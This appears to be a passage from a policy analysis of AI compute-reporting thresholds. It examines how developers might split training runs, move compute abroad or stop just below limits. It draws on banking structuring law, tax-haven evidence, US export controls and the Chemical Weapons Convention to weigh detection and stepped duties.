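Unclear rules also weaken deterrence. A developer that relied on a defensible reading would probably escape a fine if the Commission later disagreed. It would still face the restriction, because the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, even if nobody notified the Commission. With F at zero, deterring the example developer requires a detection probability of 50%, compared with 9% when it expects a fine of $900 million. Settling the disputed readings in advance would therefore encourage truthful reporting more than considerably raising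 the maximum fine.

The guidelines partly address this. A developer should estimate its total before pre-training begins, document its assumptions, and keep monitoring if the first estimate is below the threshold. A notification must give the total to two significant figures and describe the method. But a developer that thinks it is below the threshold sends no notification, so officials will see its assumptions only if they ask for them. No set of definitions will be final either. Erben and colleagues warn that each one gives developers a reason to choose designs that meet its wording but defeat its purpose.

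### Dividing a run

A developer that spreads its run over several cloud providers has the same duty under the AI Act as before. If the example developer divides its main run equally among three providers, it has still trained one model with 2×10^25 FLOP. But each provider has a record of only about 6.7×10^24 FLOP, so none of them can see a reportable run, and splitting therefore reduces p, the probability of detection.

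Suppose p is 30% when one provider hosts the whole run. With the $900 million fine, concealment has an expected cost of $330 million, so the developer does better by reporting, which has an expected cost of $100 million. If splitting the run lowers p to 5%, the expected cost of concealment falls to $55 million, and concealing becomes cheaper.

Splitting a training run among cloud providers can be lawful when the duty to report falls on the providers. If a law requires them to report customers who use more than a certain amount of compute, but does not require them to combine accounts across providers, a developer who stays below that amount with each provider does not break that law. The developer must still meet any reporting duty of its own.

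American banking law has dealt with this problem for decades. Since the 1970s banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government. The duty belongs to the bank, so a customer who paid in $9,000 on each of three days could argue that nobody had failed to report anything. In 1986 Congress created a separate offence of structuring, which means breaking up cash transactions to avoid the report. It applies even if the customer earned the money lawfully and has paid tax on it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. Banks must also add together cash transactions made on the same day when they know that one person is behind them.

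The offence is the dividing itself, so a prosecutor doesn't have to show that the money came from crime. The parallel with compute is imperfect, because a cash report usually has no consequences for an honest customer, so most customers have little to gain from avoiding one. But a developer that expects a compute report to cost it $100 million has a strong reason to split its training run, even if its model is harmless.

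### Whether cloud records would reveal it

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that cloud providers could detect most splitting with data they largely collect already. For each large job, a provider would record the total number of operations, the speed of the work and the rate at which the machines exchange data, without needing to see the customer's code or training data. A job high on all three measures counts as training, and a job high on one or two counts as possible training. They suggest a cut-off of 10^24 FLOP for a single job, compared with the legal threshold of 10^26, so that the parts of a divided run still show up.

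The next step is to add up all of one customer's possible training jobs, including jobs that follow one another and jobs that run at the same time while exchanging a lot of data. If the sum passes the legal threshold, officials inspect the customer. Disguising the work would not help much, according to Seferis and Fist, because a developer can add misleading activity to a job but cannot remove the computation that training needs.

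The method will produce false alarms. With a legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a company that trained twelve unrelated models with 10^24 FLOP each would be flagged for inspection. Seferis and Fist accept this because they expect only a few companies to be able to afford such work, and they think missing a run is worse than making an unnecessary inspection.

They did not test the method on real workloads. They reason through each possible form of splitting, and note that the public data on cloud jobs does not represent the largest training runs. Their conclusion therefore depends on assumptions, including that fewer than ten cloud providers can host a frontier run. If there were many more, officials would have to collect and compare far more records. A developer that owns its data centres is a harder case, because only the developer has detailed records.

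Customer identification is just as important, since the method adds up jobs by customer. If the example developer rented chips through three companies with no visible connection, the records would show three customers with 6.7×10^24 FLOP each. If those companies used different cloud providers, each provider would see only a third of the run, even with correct customer names, unless the providers shared records. Seferis and Fist say that providers have only partly begun to share such records, and that the main obstacle is political, because the United States, the EU and China would all have to cooperate. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, also consider detection difficult without this sharing. They found that work on customer identification was too slow to keep up with the risk, although they were unsure how likely developers were to try splitting runs.

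Seferis and Fist also assume that a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months. They aim to make a hidden run take three years or more, by which time the model would be out of date. They do not claim to stop a developer who is willing to wait that long.

The method has one acknowledged technical weakness. If separate groups of chips could train parts of a model with almost no communication between them, officials would have little evidence that the jobs belonged together. The experiments that Seferis and Fist discuss involved models of up to a billion parameters, far smaller than those at the frontier. Kryś and colleagues describe startups that had trained models of about 10 billion parameters using chips on different continents. These models did worse on standard tests than others of their size, but regulators may not be able to rely for long on the gap between such experiments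 and commercial models.

### What splitting costs the developer

A developer could also avoid the large cloud providers and use its own chips at many small sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that the hardware for such undeclared training would cost about $31 million at 10^25 FLOP and $3.8 billion at 10^26.

Only part of the $31 million belongs in e, the cost of concealment, because a developer would also need chips for a declared run. Rahman estimates that dispersed training at 10^25 FLOP costs about three times as much as training in one place, so about $20 million of the total is extra. If e is $20 million for the example developer, the detection probability needed for truthful reporting falls from 50% to 40% with the $1 million fine, and from 9% to 7% with the $900 million fine. The developer's run is twice as large as the one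 in the estimate, so the true e would be higher, but it would have to reach $100 million to make concealment unprofitable regardless of the detection probability.

At 10^26 FLOP, the extra cost of hiding a run could deter most concealment with little enforcement. If two-thirds of the $3.8 billion were extra there too, e would be about $2.5 billion. A 50% chance of a $2 billion restriction gives reporting an expected cost of only $1 billion, so concealment would cost more than reporting even if nobody ever discovered it. The real figure for e is lower because the developer could resell the chips or use them for other work. Even so, small hidden sites look like a serious problem for a threshold of 10^25 and a much smaller one for a threshold of 10^26.

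A developer that runs successive stages of training in different cloud accounts has almost no extra costs. Seferis and Fist consider this the simplest and cheapest way to split a training run, because the technical work stays nearly the same. It would also be the easiest to detect from shared customer records. Sharing those records would therefore raise p for developers that use this method and raise e for those that switch to a more expensive one.

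### Rules for counting related runs together

The simplest legal remedy is a running total for each model that continues across stages, suppliers and companies. The Commission has largely adopted this for work done over time. It considers a model's life to begin with the main pre-training run and treats later development by or for the developer as part of the same model, so a developer cannot restart the count by renaming an improved version. For chips designed to fall just below a legal threshold, and runs that stop just short of one, the remedy is instead to change the threshold.

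Adding up compute across companies is harder. If one company trains a model for another, the guidelines treat the company that places it on the market as the provider. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator. An independent company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result only if it changes the model significantly. The European Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* says such companies will become responsible only in exceptional circumstances.

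The one-third test spares thousands of small firms that adapt existing models, but it leaves a gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 9×10^24 FLOP and an unrelated company adds 2.9×10^24. The finished model was trained with 1.19×10^25 FLOP, but the first company stayed below the threshold and the second below one-third. If the two companies planned this together, the Commission could argue that one was acting on the other's behalf. That argument would be easier to win if a clause combined the compute of affiliates and of companies working to a common plan. The part covering affiliates could follow California's affiliate clause, which combines revenue.

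A law also has to define which runs are related. Following each model's ancestry would be more accurate than adding up everything a company trained in a year. The ancestry total would include the compute used to produce the model's weights and any private data made for it. A company-wide total would be easy to apply, but it would measure the size of the company and treat twelve small models as one large one. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 8×10^24 FLOP and adapts it into six specialised versions, using 5×10^23 FLOP for each. Counted by ancestry, each version totals 8.5×10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. If all six versions count as one model, as the Commission's broad definition might suggest, the total is 1.1×10^25 FLOP and the developer must report.

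An anti-structuring offence would prohibit dividing training to avoid a report, including in ways that the counting rules fail to anticipate. A developer could then no longer escape a fine through a clever reading of the rules. If the offence carried a $900 million fine, the required detection probability in the earlier example would fall from 50% back to 9%. Prosecutors would need evidence of purpose, such as internal messages, which may be difficult to obtain without help from staff.

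The banking offence also shows that such a rule can catch innocent people. In 2013 the US tax agency seized about $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a restaurant in Iowa and regularly deposited its cash in sums below $10,000. Prosecutors did not charge her and later dropped the case. A Treasury inspector found in 2017 that most seizures in a sample of structuring cases involved lawfully earned money. Congress responded in 2019 by limiting the agency's seizures in such cases to money from an illegal source or money structured to conceal another crime.

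Developers have many ordinary reasons to divide training. Kryś and colleagues note that several AI companies already train single models across multiple data centres, and they expect limits on electricity supply to make this more common. A developer may also use several cloud providers because no single provider has enough chips available, or train in stages to check the results before spending more. If the law treated divided training alone as proof of guilt, developers would risk conviction for any of these practices.

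A narrower offence would apply only if the combined run exceeded the threshold, the developer did not report it, and the authority could prove that the developer divided the work to avoid reporting. A developer that used ten data centres and reported the full total would not commit this offence, and neither would one that ended its run below the threshold, at 9×10^24 FLOP. The authority would lose some cases in which the developer did intend to avoid reporting but the authority could not prove it. It could still penalise the developer in those cases for failing to report, as long as the counting rules made clear that the runs counted as one.

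## Moving compute to another jurisdiction

A developer that expects a report to lead to a restriction can train its model in a country that doesn't require reporting. This is usually lawful avoidance when the home country's reporting duty covers only computers inside its borders. Whether moving is worthwhile depends on its cost and on whether the duty also applies to the developer's training abroad.

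### What it costs to move

Training is easier to move than most industrial work. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to travel 10,000 km through optical fibre and back. That delay would badly slow chips that exchange data constantly, but it hardly matters to engineers supervising a cluster from another continent. Training data is also easy to send. As plain text, 4.2 trillion tokens take up roughly 17 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in under four hours. Services that answer users in real time benefit more from being near them, but reporting thresholds count the compute used for training.

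Renting chips costs little compared with a restriction. Suppose an Nvidia H100 runs at 40% of its top speed and rents for $2.50 an hour. The example developer's main run then costs about $35 million. If a foreign provider charges 50% more, and contracts and security add $10 million, moving costs about $28 million extra. The developer might also see a 10% risk that a government cuts off the foreign chips, at a loss of $200 million. The expected cost of moving is then about $48 million, compared with $100 million for reporting at home, so the developer moves. It would stay if it thought a report had less than about a 24% chance of causing a restriction.

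These invented figures assume a developer that rents its data centre. A developer that owns one can't move the building or the grid connection, and replacing them may take years. Access to electricity can also outweigh every other consideration in choosing a location. The Institute for Progress' *Speed for Security Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026) describes American data centres stuck in queues for a grid connection. A regulator therefore can't infer from location alone that a developer went abroad to avoid reporting, because it may have gone for power.

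Political risk grows with the length of the commitment. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that much of the computing capacity in Southeast Asia will serve Chinese customers who have reserved it for five to seven years. During that time, either the host country or the country that supplies the chips may change its rules.

### What the duty follows

Moving a training run ends a duty only if the duty depends on where the computers are.

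| The duty depends on | Example | Effect of training abroad | What a firm must change to escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | A reporting law for data centres inside one country | Ends the duty | Where it trains |
| Owner | A rule for firms with headquarters in listed countries | None | Its headquarters, and its parent's |
| Market | The EU AI Act | None | Where it offers the model |
| Supply | US export controls on American chips | None while the run uses those chips | Its chips |

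Laws often combine these. New York's act still covers a developer that trains in Texas and sells in New York. The American rule discussed below combines the origin of the chips with the location of the customer's headquarters.

Companies can also move their headquarters. For years, American firms lowered their taxes by merging with a smaller foreign company and adopting its legal home. The AI company Manus moved from China to Singapore in 2025, though it had several possible reasons. A test based on the ultimate parent company makes such a move harder, because a subsidiary with a new address still belongs to the same group.

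### What happened to bank deposits

The best evidence on relocation comes from tax. In April 2009 the G20 governments threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least twelve treaties on exchanging bank information. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year. Under these treaties a tax office could request information about a particular person only if it already had grounds for suspicion.

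Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman measured the effect in *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (2014). They used quarterly figures from the Bank for International Settlements on the deposits that residents of each country held in 13 major havens, and compared how deposits changed when a country and a haven signed a treaty with how they changed between pairs that had not signed one. A treaty between France and Switzerland, for example, reduced French residents' deposits in Switzerland by about 11%. Little of this money seems to have returned to the owners' home countries. Much of it moved to havens that had no treaty with those countries, and the total held in havens stayed roughly the same. The havens with the fewest treaties gained customers.

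Most deposits didn't move. Some owners had presumably declared their money, and others may have thought a request about them was unlikely. The data also classify deposits by their immediate owner, so if a French resident transferred a Swiss account to a shell company in Panama, it appeared as Panamanian. Part of the measured fall may therefore reflect changes in the recorded owner.

Automatic exchange of account information covered more countries and did not depend on suspicion. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a standard in 2014 under which banks report foreign customers' balances and income every year, and tax offices pass the data to the customers' home countries. For many shell companies, the bank must identify the people who control them. About 50 jurisdictions began exchanging data in 2017, and about 50 more in 2018.

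In a 2019 OECD working paper, Pierce O'Reilly, Kevin Parra Ramirez and Michael Stemmer estimated that automatic exchange also reduced foreign-owned deposits in international financial centres, by 22% on average. Elisa Casi, Christoph Spengel and Barbara Stage studied different countries and dates in *Cross-border Tax Evasion after the Common Reporting Standard* (2020) and found that offshore deposits fell by 11.5%. They also found signs that money was moving to the United States, the one major economy that had not joined the standard.

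Some owners avoided reporting by changing assets rather than countries, since the standard covers financial accounts but not houses. Jeanne Bomare and Ségal Le Guern Herry estimated that about a quarter of the money that left the havens went into foreign property. Even so, the EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* concluded that offshore evasion by individuals had fallen by a factor of about three in ten years, and attributed much of the decline to automatic exchange.

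If only a few countries required compute reporting, some rented training would probably move elsewhere, and not much more of it would become visible. Wider coverage should work better, and it may take fewer countries than it did in banking, because a cluster of 10,000 H100s needs a suitable building and more than ten megawatts of power, while a deposit can move in a day to an island with hardly any infrastructure. But there are only a few large developers, so a single country that stayed out could attract a large share of the runs that matter.

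### Chinese firms that rent abroad

Chinese AI companies provide the clearest examples of offshore computing. American export controls have kept them from buying Nvidia's best chips, but until November 2026 the controls generally let them rent the same chips in another country. Tan cites a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, a Blackwell model, through a Japanese cloud provider. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have also sought restricted technology through foreign cloud services.

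Tan considers INF Tech's 2,300 chips enough to fine-tune a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. Whether they are too few depends on how much compute a frontier model takes. If the chips are B200s running at 40% of their top speed, they could complete the example developer's run of 2×10^25 FLOP in under four months, but would need about 18 months to reach 10^26 FLOP. A single rented cluster of this size could therefore train a model that passes the European threshold.

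These firms went abroad because they could not buy the chips at home, so their behaviour is good evidence that training can move, but not that a reporting duty would make it move. Tan's view of why they did not rent chips in the United States, which they could also have done, is more relevant to reporting. Tan thinks they most likely preferred other countries because the US government can more easily collect intelligence inside its own borders. But information about Chinese use of American data centres is limited, and price or availability could explain some of the preference.

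### The American rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department extended its export controls to this kind of renting. The department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) as an interim final rule, so it took effect at once while the public can still comment. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau said the aim was to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on shipping chips.

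The rule requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips to a data centre if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide "significant" compute to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, so a Singaporean firm that belongs to a Shenzhen-based group counts as Chinese. Officials will decide each application on its merits.

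"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its top speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, and roughly 760 H100s reach the threshold. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 are enough. INF Tech's cluster would have been about seven times the threshold, and Tencent's about 45 times.

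This is a low threshold for training. At 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s would need more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than two years to complete the example developer's main run. The cluster threshold in the revoked American executive order was more than 100 times higher, but that order only required a report. The new rule can stop the service altogether, so a customer has a much stronger reason to stay below its threshold.

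The rule covers several possible workarounds. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, explains that the 12,000,000 TPP can be at one data centre or spread over "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one. A data centre that starts serving Chinese customers after it has received its chips also needs a licence. Putting American chips in foreign-made servers doesn't avoid the rule, because the usual exemption for products with a small American content does not apply.

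Power and cooling limits are pushing the largest clusters beyond single data centres (Shilov, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, 2026). If the rule counted each site separately, an operator could serve a large Chinese customer from several ordinary buildings. Counting an operator's sites together prevents this, but a customer might still rent 11 million TPP from each of three unconnected operators. If the customer joined the sites to train one model, the sites might become linked. If it used them for separate jobs, such as generating data at one and fine-tuning at another, each operator could remain below the threshold. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Separating it would be lawful and may produce bunching just under 12 million TPP.

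Commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of shops and social media, are also exempt, so a customer has a reason to describe a language model as a recommender. Counting the chips will not show which it is, and Tan notes that cloud providers generally say they do not monitor customers' workloads, although they have the technical means.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. This reverses the usual incentive, because reporting avoids a restriction instead of triggering one. Sellers have little reason to hide such a shipment, though a buyer may want to pretend to have an American parent.

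The bureau also intends to watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It says the consequences could include import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. A host country that might have profited from lax enforcement, as the least compliant tax havens did, therefore risks losing its own supply of chips. The United States has used this kind of leverage before. A 2010 law required foreign banks to report on their American customers or face a 30% tax on certain payments from the United States, and most large banks complied.

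This leverage lasts only while the supply is hard to replace. Tan warns that compliance costs could push foreign data centres towards Chinese chips, although Chinese suppliers currently have few to export. American policy has also been unstable. The bureau warned cloud providers in its *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025 that they might be assisting an unlicensed export by helping to train certain models. It never enforced that rule, which the new rule formally rescinds.

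### Ninety days to disclose

Some operators were already providing significant compute to Chinese companies when the rule appeared. To continue, they must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". If the bureau takes four months to decide, an operator that applied on the first day will still miss the deadline, having already disclosed its customer. Tan cites US government audits that found the bureau was already overstretched by its work on hardware.

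An application has to identify the customer and the amount of compute. Officials can use these details to find out when the service began, who supplied the chips and what the supplier knew. Whether that earlier service was lawful is in dispute.

According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security issued an advisory opinion in 2009 that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to the export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. Operators can cite these statements. Wiley concludes that, before November 2026, the controls did not bar data centres from offering remote access to customers in countries that could not receive the chips.

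The opposing argument depends on how the operator obtained its chips. The bureau said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, that exporters had needed a licence since November 2023 to send advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered firms anywhere in the world. Officials might argue that chips bought to fill one Chinese customer's order were really for that customer, even if a Malaysian company owned them. Morrison Foerster call the new rule's assertions about past deployments "significant but contestable".

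The May guidance also said that genuine operators could keep using their chips for now, and it referred exporters to the voluntary self-disclosure procedure. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) suggests that this referral may signal closer scrutiny of past transactions. An operator that accepts this interpretation will expect its history to be considered alongside any application it makes.

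Suppose an operator faces the same figures as the example developer. If it applies for a licence, it has a 50% chance of losing a Chinese customer worth $200 million. If it is caught continuing without one, it loses the customer and another $900 million through export restrictions. Like the developer, an operator with no past violations does better to apply if the chance of detection is at least 9%.

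A second operator is in the same position, except that disclosure would bring an expected penalty of $150 million for past service. Applying would therefore cost it $250 million, while quietly ending the service would cost $200 million, assuming nobody later investigates its past. It will continue in secret if the probability of detection is below about 16% and stop if it is higher, so it will not apply in either case. The bureau would receive applications mainly from operators with little to hide, and raising the penalty for past service would make this worse. Leniency programmes address the problem by fixing in advance what an applicant will pay for conduct it discloses.

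The strength of the threat also depends on which chips an operator plans to use. The threatened restrictions are a heavy penalty for a firm that buys new American chips every year, but a much lighter one for a firm that plans to run its current chips until they wear out or replace them with Chinese ones.

### What Washington can see

Before the rule, some analysts argued that the United States should let Chinese firms rent chips because renting leaves records. Heim and Egan (2023) pointed out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that a government loses control over a chip once it is sold, whereas a cloud provider can meter a customer's use and cut it off at any time. They wanted providers to verify their largest customers' identities and refuse only those customers on the US list of restricted entities. Providers would also report twice a year how much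 compute they sold to each region, so that officials could notice a rise in small jobs that might be parts of one larger run. Heim and Egan warned that a blanket ban would shift demand to less regulated countries.

Tan adds that US law allows the government to obtain intelligence from US cloud providers about foreigners outside the country. Open access might therefore let Washington see what Chinese developers can do, and preserve a threat it could use later.

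One objection is that if the chips are dangerous enough to keep out of China, renting out their computing power defeats much of the purpose. The Chinese developer also keeps the trained model after the provider cuts it off. The US may have poor visibility where it most needs it, because Chinese firms have mostly rented in third countries, and American intelligence powers reach a Malaysian-owned data centre far less easily than a US cloud provider. Heim and Egan also assumed that the models of 2023 did not yet pose national security risks that justified strong restrictions. The US government no longer takes that view, as its withdrawal of two American models in June 2026 shows.

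The case for open access has a further difficulty. Information about a customer is useful to the government mainly if the government might act on it, and a customer that expects this has a reason to go elsewhere. Tan's explanation of why Chinese firms avoid American data centres suggests that some already have. Washington would keep receiving the information only while customers believed it would not act on it.

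The new rule may even improve the government's knowledge of foreign data centres outside American ownership, since applications will name customers that it previously had to discover for itself. The rule could also push some demand into the United States, where the bureau has few means of restricting access to data centres because domestic chip sales are not exports. Tan foresaw that a rule for foreign data centres alone would encourage Chinese firms to try American ones. A bill to cover both, the Remote Access Security Act, had passed the House of Representatives by May 2026. If it became law, the remaining demand would have to move to smaller foreign providers, Chinese chips or concealed access, all of which would be less visible to Washington.

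### The European approach

The EU AI Act avoids most of these problems because its duties for general-purpose models apply to any provider that places one on the European market, regardless of where the provider has its headquarters or trained the model. The example developer would therefore have to notify the Commission of its main run even if it rented every chip in Malaysia. A provider established outside the EU must also generally appoint a representative inside it.

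To escape, the developer would have to withhold the model from Europe. Suppose a fifth of its $30 billion turnover comes from the EU and it earns a 20% profit on those sales. Staying out for a year would cost it $1.2 billion, and staying out for a month would cost as much as the expected cost of reporting. A developer with few European customers has less to lose. Some large firms have also held back particular products. In 2024 Meta withheld the image-reading versions of its Llama models from European users, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment, although its complaint was largely about data protection law.

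Under the market test, a developer can't avoid the duty by moving, but moving can still make the duty easier to evade. The Commission can demand records from the provider, but it may have no practical way to get a foreign cloud company's bills to check them against. With a $900 million fine, the example developer conceals its run if it thinks the chance of detection is below 9%, and using a data centre in an uncooperative country may well reduce the chance to less than that.

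A Chinese developer has another reason not to disclose its compute. If it trained a model on American chips in Southeast Asia and wants to offer that model in Europe, the AI Act requires it to document the compute it used. The Act obliges the Commission to protect confidential information, but the developer may still worry that a truthful figure will reach US officials and lead them to the data centre it used.

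## Setting thresholds and duties in steps

A developer has the strongest reason to stay below a compute threshold when every duty and possible restriction begins there. Economists call such a threshold a notch, because the burden jumps at that point instead of rising gradually. Legislators can divide the jump into steps. A law might require a short notice at a low level of compute and inspections at a higher one, and impose a restriction only on further evidence, such as tests of what the model can do.

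### Why firms stop just below a line

For the example developer, crossing 10^25 FLOP and reporting it has an expected cost of $100 million. Suppose each doubling of training compute adds $300 million to a model's value, after the cost of the chips. A firm facing the same threshold that planned a run of 1.2×10^25 FLOP would gain about $79 million by exceeding the threshold, so it does better to stop at 10^25, as does any firm planning a run up to about 1.26×10^25. The example developer would lose $300 million by halving its run of 2×10^25, which is more than the expected cost of reporting, so it has to choose between reporting and concealing.

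If crossing the threshold cost a firm only $1 million, shrinking a run to stay under it would be worthwhile only if the planned run were within about 0.2% of the threshold. Most firms would then train the model they wanted and file the report.

With the larger cost, a regulator that could see every run would find many just below 10^25 FLOP and few just above it. Economists call this bunching and use it to measure how strongly firms respond to a notch. A Spanish tax rule closely parallels compute reporting because crossing its threshold brought a firm closer scrutiny from officials but did not change how much tax it owed.

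Spain's Large Taxpayers Unit monitors firms with more than €6 million in annual revenue and has more auditors per taxpayer than the rest of the tax authority. In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) found that firms bunch below this threshold to avoid the closer monitoring. They estimated a smooth curve of how many firms would report each level of revenue without the threshold, then compared it with the actual numbers near €6 million. Their data came from the accounts that firms must file by law and covered more than 80% of registered businesses with revenue between €3 million and €9 million from 1995 to 2007.

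In a working-paper version, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015) estimated that firms reduced their reported revenue by €94,000 on average, or about 1.6%. Many firms can't easily adjust their figures, but those that bunched below the threshold reported between €276,000 and €520,000 less than they otherwise would have, or 4.6% to 8.7% of their revenue.

Some of these firms probably falsified their accounts. Firms just below the line reported unusually high spending on materials and unusually low wages for their revenue. Actually selling less would not explain both patterns, although Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez caution that the ratios do not prove cause and effect. The response was stronger among manufacturers and wholesalers than among shops and restaurants. Sales between businesses leave more records, so an extra auditor can find more.

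An inspection threshold for compute could have a similar effect. A developer that rents its chips has more to fear from an inspection than a developer with its own data centre, because its cloud provider has detailed bills. It therefore has more reason to stay below the threshold. Regulators would find this bunching hard to measure, because the Spanish method needs data on thousands of firms and an AI regulator may see a few dozen runs a year. The regulator would have to ask individual developers why their runs ended just below the threshold, for example at 9.8×10^24 FLOP.

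### Chips built to fit below export limits

Nvidia has repeatedly redesigned its products to meet American export limits. The controls of October 2022 covered chips with both a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and a data exchange rate with other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The A100 met both conditions. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second, so Nvidia could export it without a licence.

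In October 2023 the US government removed the data-rate condition, which brought the A800 under the controls. Nvidia responded with two more products. The RTX 4090D, a graphics card for games, had a TPP of about 4,700, down from about 5,300 for the original RTX 4090. The H20, a data-centre chip, had a TPP of about 2,370, just under another limit of 2,400 in the new rule. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it would need a licence for the H20 as well.

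This was lawful avoidance. Nvidia published the specifications, so officials could see what it was selling. The limits had some of their intended effect, since the H20 had less than half the A100's arithmetic speed. But the H20's memory was faster than that of the H100, a much more powerful chip that Nvidia could not sell in China. The limits did not cover memory speed, which matters a great deal when a trained model answers users. A threshold on one quantity gives a designer a reason to improve the others, much as a threshold on training compute gives a developer a reason to improve a model in ways the counting rules don't cover.

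### The chemical weapons ladder

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sets duties in steps. Companies declare their work with certain chemicals to their own government, which passes the declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). At larger quantities, OPCW inspectors may visit. The Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules, by their danger and their commercial use. It also covers large factories that make other organic chemicals, because they could switch to making weapons.

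The inspection terms in the table come from a British government guide for companies, UKNA's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016). Quantities are per plant site per year.

| Chemicals | Declaration above | Inspection possible above | Minimum notice | Maximum inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 (nerve agents, ricin) | Almost any amount | Any declared production | 24 hours | No limit |
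| Schedule 2 (some commercial uses) | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 (large commercial uses) | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes for some types | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

*Thresholds*, from India's chemical weapons authority (NACWC), describes the inspection quantities as generally ten times the declaration quantities. The gap is narrower for Schedule 3. Phosgene is on that list because armies used it as a weapon, but it is also used to make polycarbonate plastic. A factory that makes 20 tonnes of it a year files nothing, one that makes 50 tonnes files a declaration, and one that makes 300 tonnes may also be inspected. Companies must also file in advance. British guidance, UKNA's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), requires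 a declaration from any site that will make more than 30 tonnes in the coming year.

None of these quantities leads to a ban on making phosgene. According to OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*, the strictest limits apply to Schedule 1 chemicals. A country may make no more than one tonne of them a year and hold no more than one tonne at any time, and producers need a licence. A phosgene maker that reports truthfully therefore faces paperwork and perhaps a day of inspection, but little risk of losing the right to produce because of its declaration.

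Sites above an inspection threshold are not necessarily inspected, either. The OPCW selects sites using a formula based on their risk and the date of their last inspection. On average, British Schedule 2 sites have been inspected every three to four years. British officials also visit newly declared sites above certain quantities before any inspection to explain the process, which reduces the burden of reporting for the first time.

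Companies have declared thousands of plant sites, so the ladder is clearly workable on a large scale, and its routine checks on declared sites have been used for decades. There is less evidence about how well it handles undeclared sites. Its main tool against them is the "challenge inspection", which any member state can demand at any site in another member state, declared or not, with only 12 hours' notice. According to UKNA, no state has ever demanded one.

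A chemist can tell from a compound's formula which schedule it belongs to before making any of it, but an AI developer can't test a model before at least some training, so the first sorting has to be based on compute.

### The same steps for compute

Suppose a law requires a short notice for every training run above 10^24 FLOP. Officials may inspect any developer that has filed a notice, and the more compute it declares, the more likely they are to inspect it. They may restrict a model only if tests show a dangerous capability. Each part of the law changes a different term in the example developer's calculation.

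The notice mainly raises e, the cost of concealment. With a single threshold at 10^25 FLOP, the developer can conceal its run by filing nothing, but with a notice at 10^24 it must either hide a run twenty times the reporting threshold or file a false figure and keep matching accounts. Suppose this costs $10 million. The notice also gives officials a number to compare with other records, which slightly raises p, the probability of detection.

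Inspections raise p much more, but they also raise c, the cost of reporting, because staff have to prepare records and answer questions. The capability test changes r, the probability that a report leads to a restriction. The table uses invented values for these changes and adds one step at a time.

| Rules | Terms that change | Detection probability | Detection needed, $1 million fine | Detection needed, $900 million fine |
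|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold at 10^25 FLOP | None | 5% | 50% | 9% |
| Notice at 10^24 added | e rises to $10 million | 7% | 45% | 8% |
| Inspections added | c rises to $5 million | 20% | 47% | 9% |
| Restriction only after tests; developer expects to pass | r falls to 0.1 | 20% | 7% | 1% |
| Restriction only after tests; developer expects to fail | r rises to 0.9 | 20% | 87% | 16% |

Under the first two sets of rules, the example developer conceals its run whatever the fine. Once officials can inspect, it reports if the fine is large. When a restriction also depends on tests and the developer expects to pass them, it reports even if the fine is small. A developer that expects to fail still reports only if the fine is large. Under a stepped law, modest penalties can therefore be enough to make most developers report, but not those with the most dangerous models.

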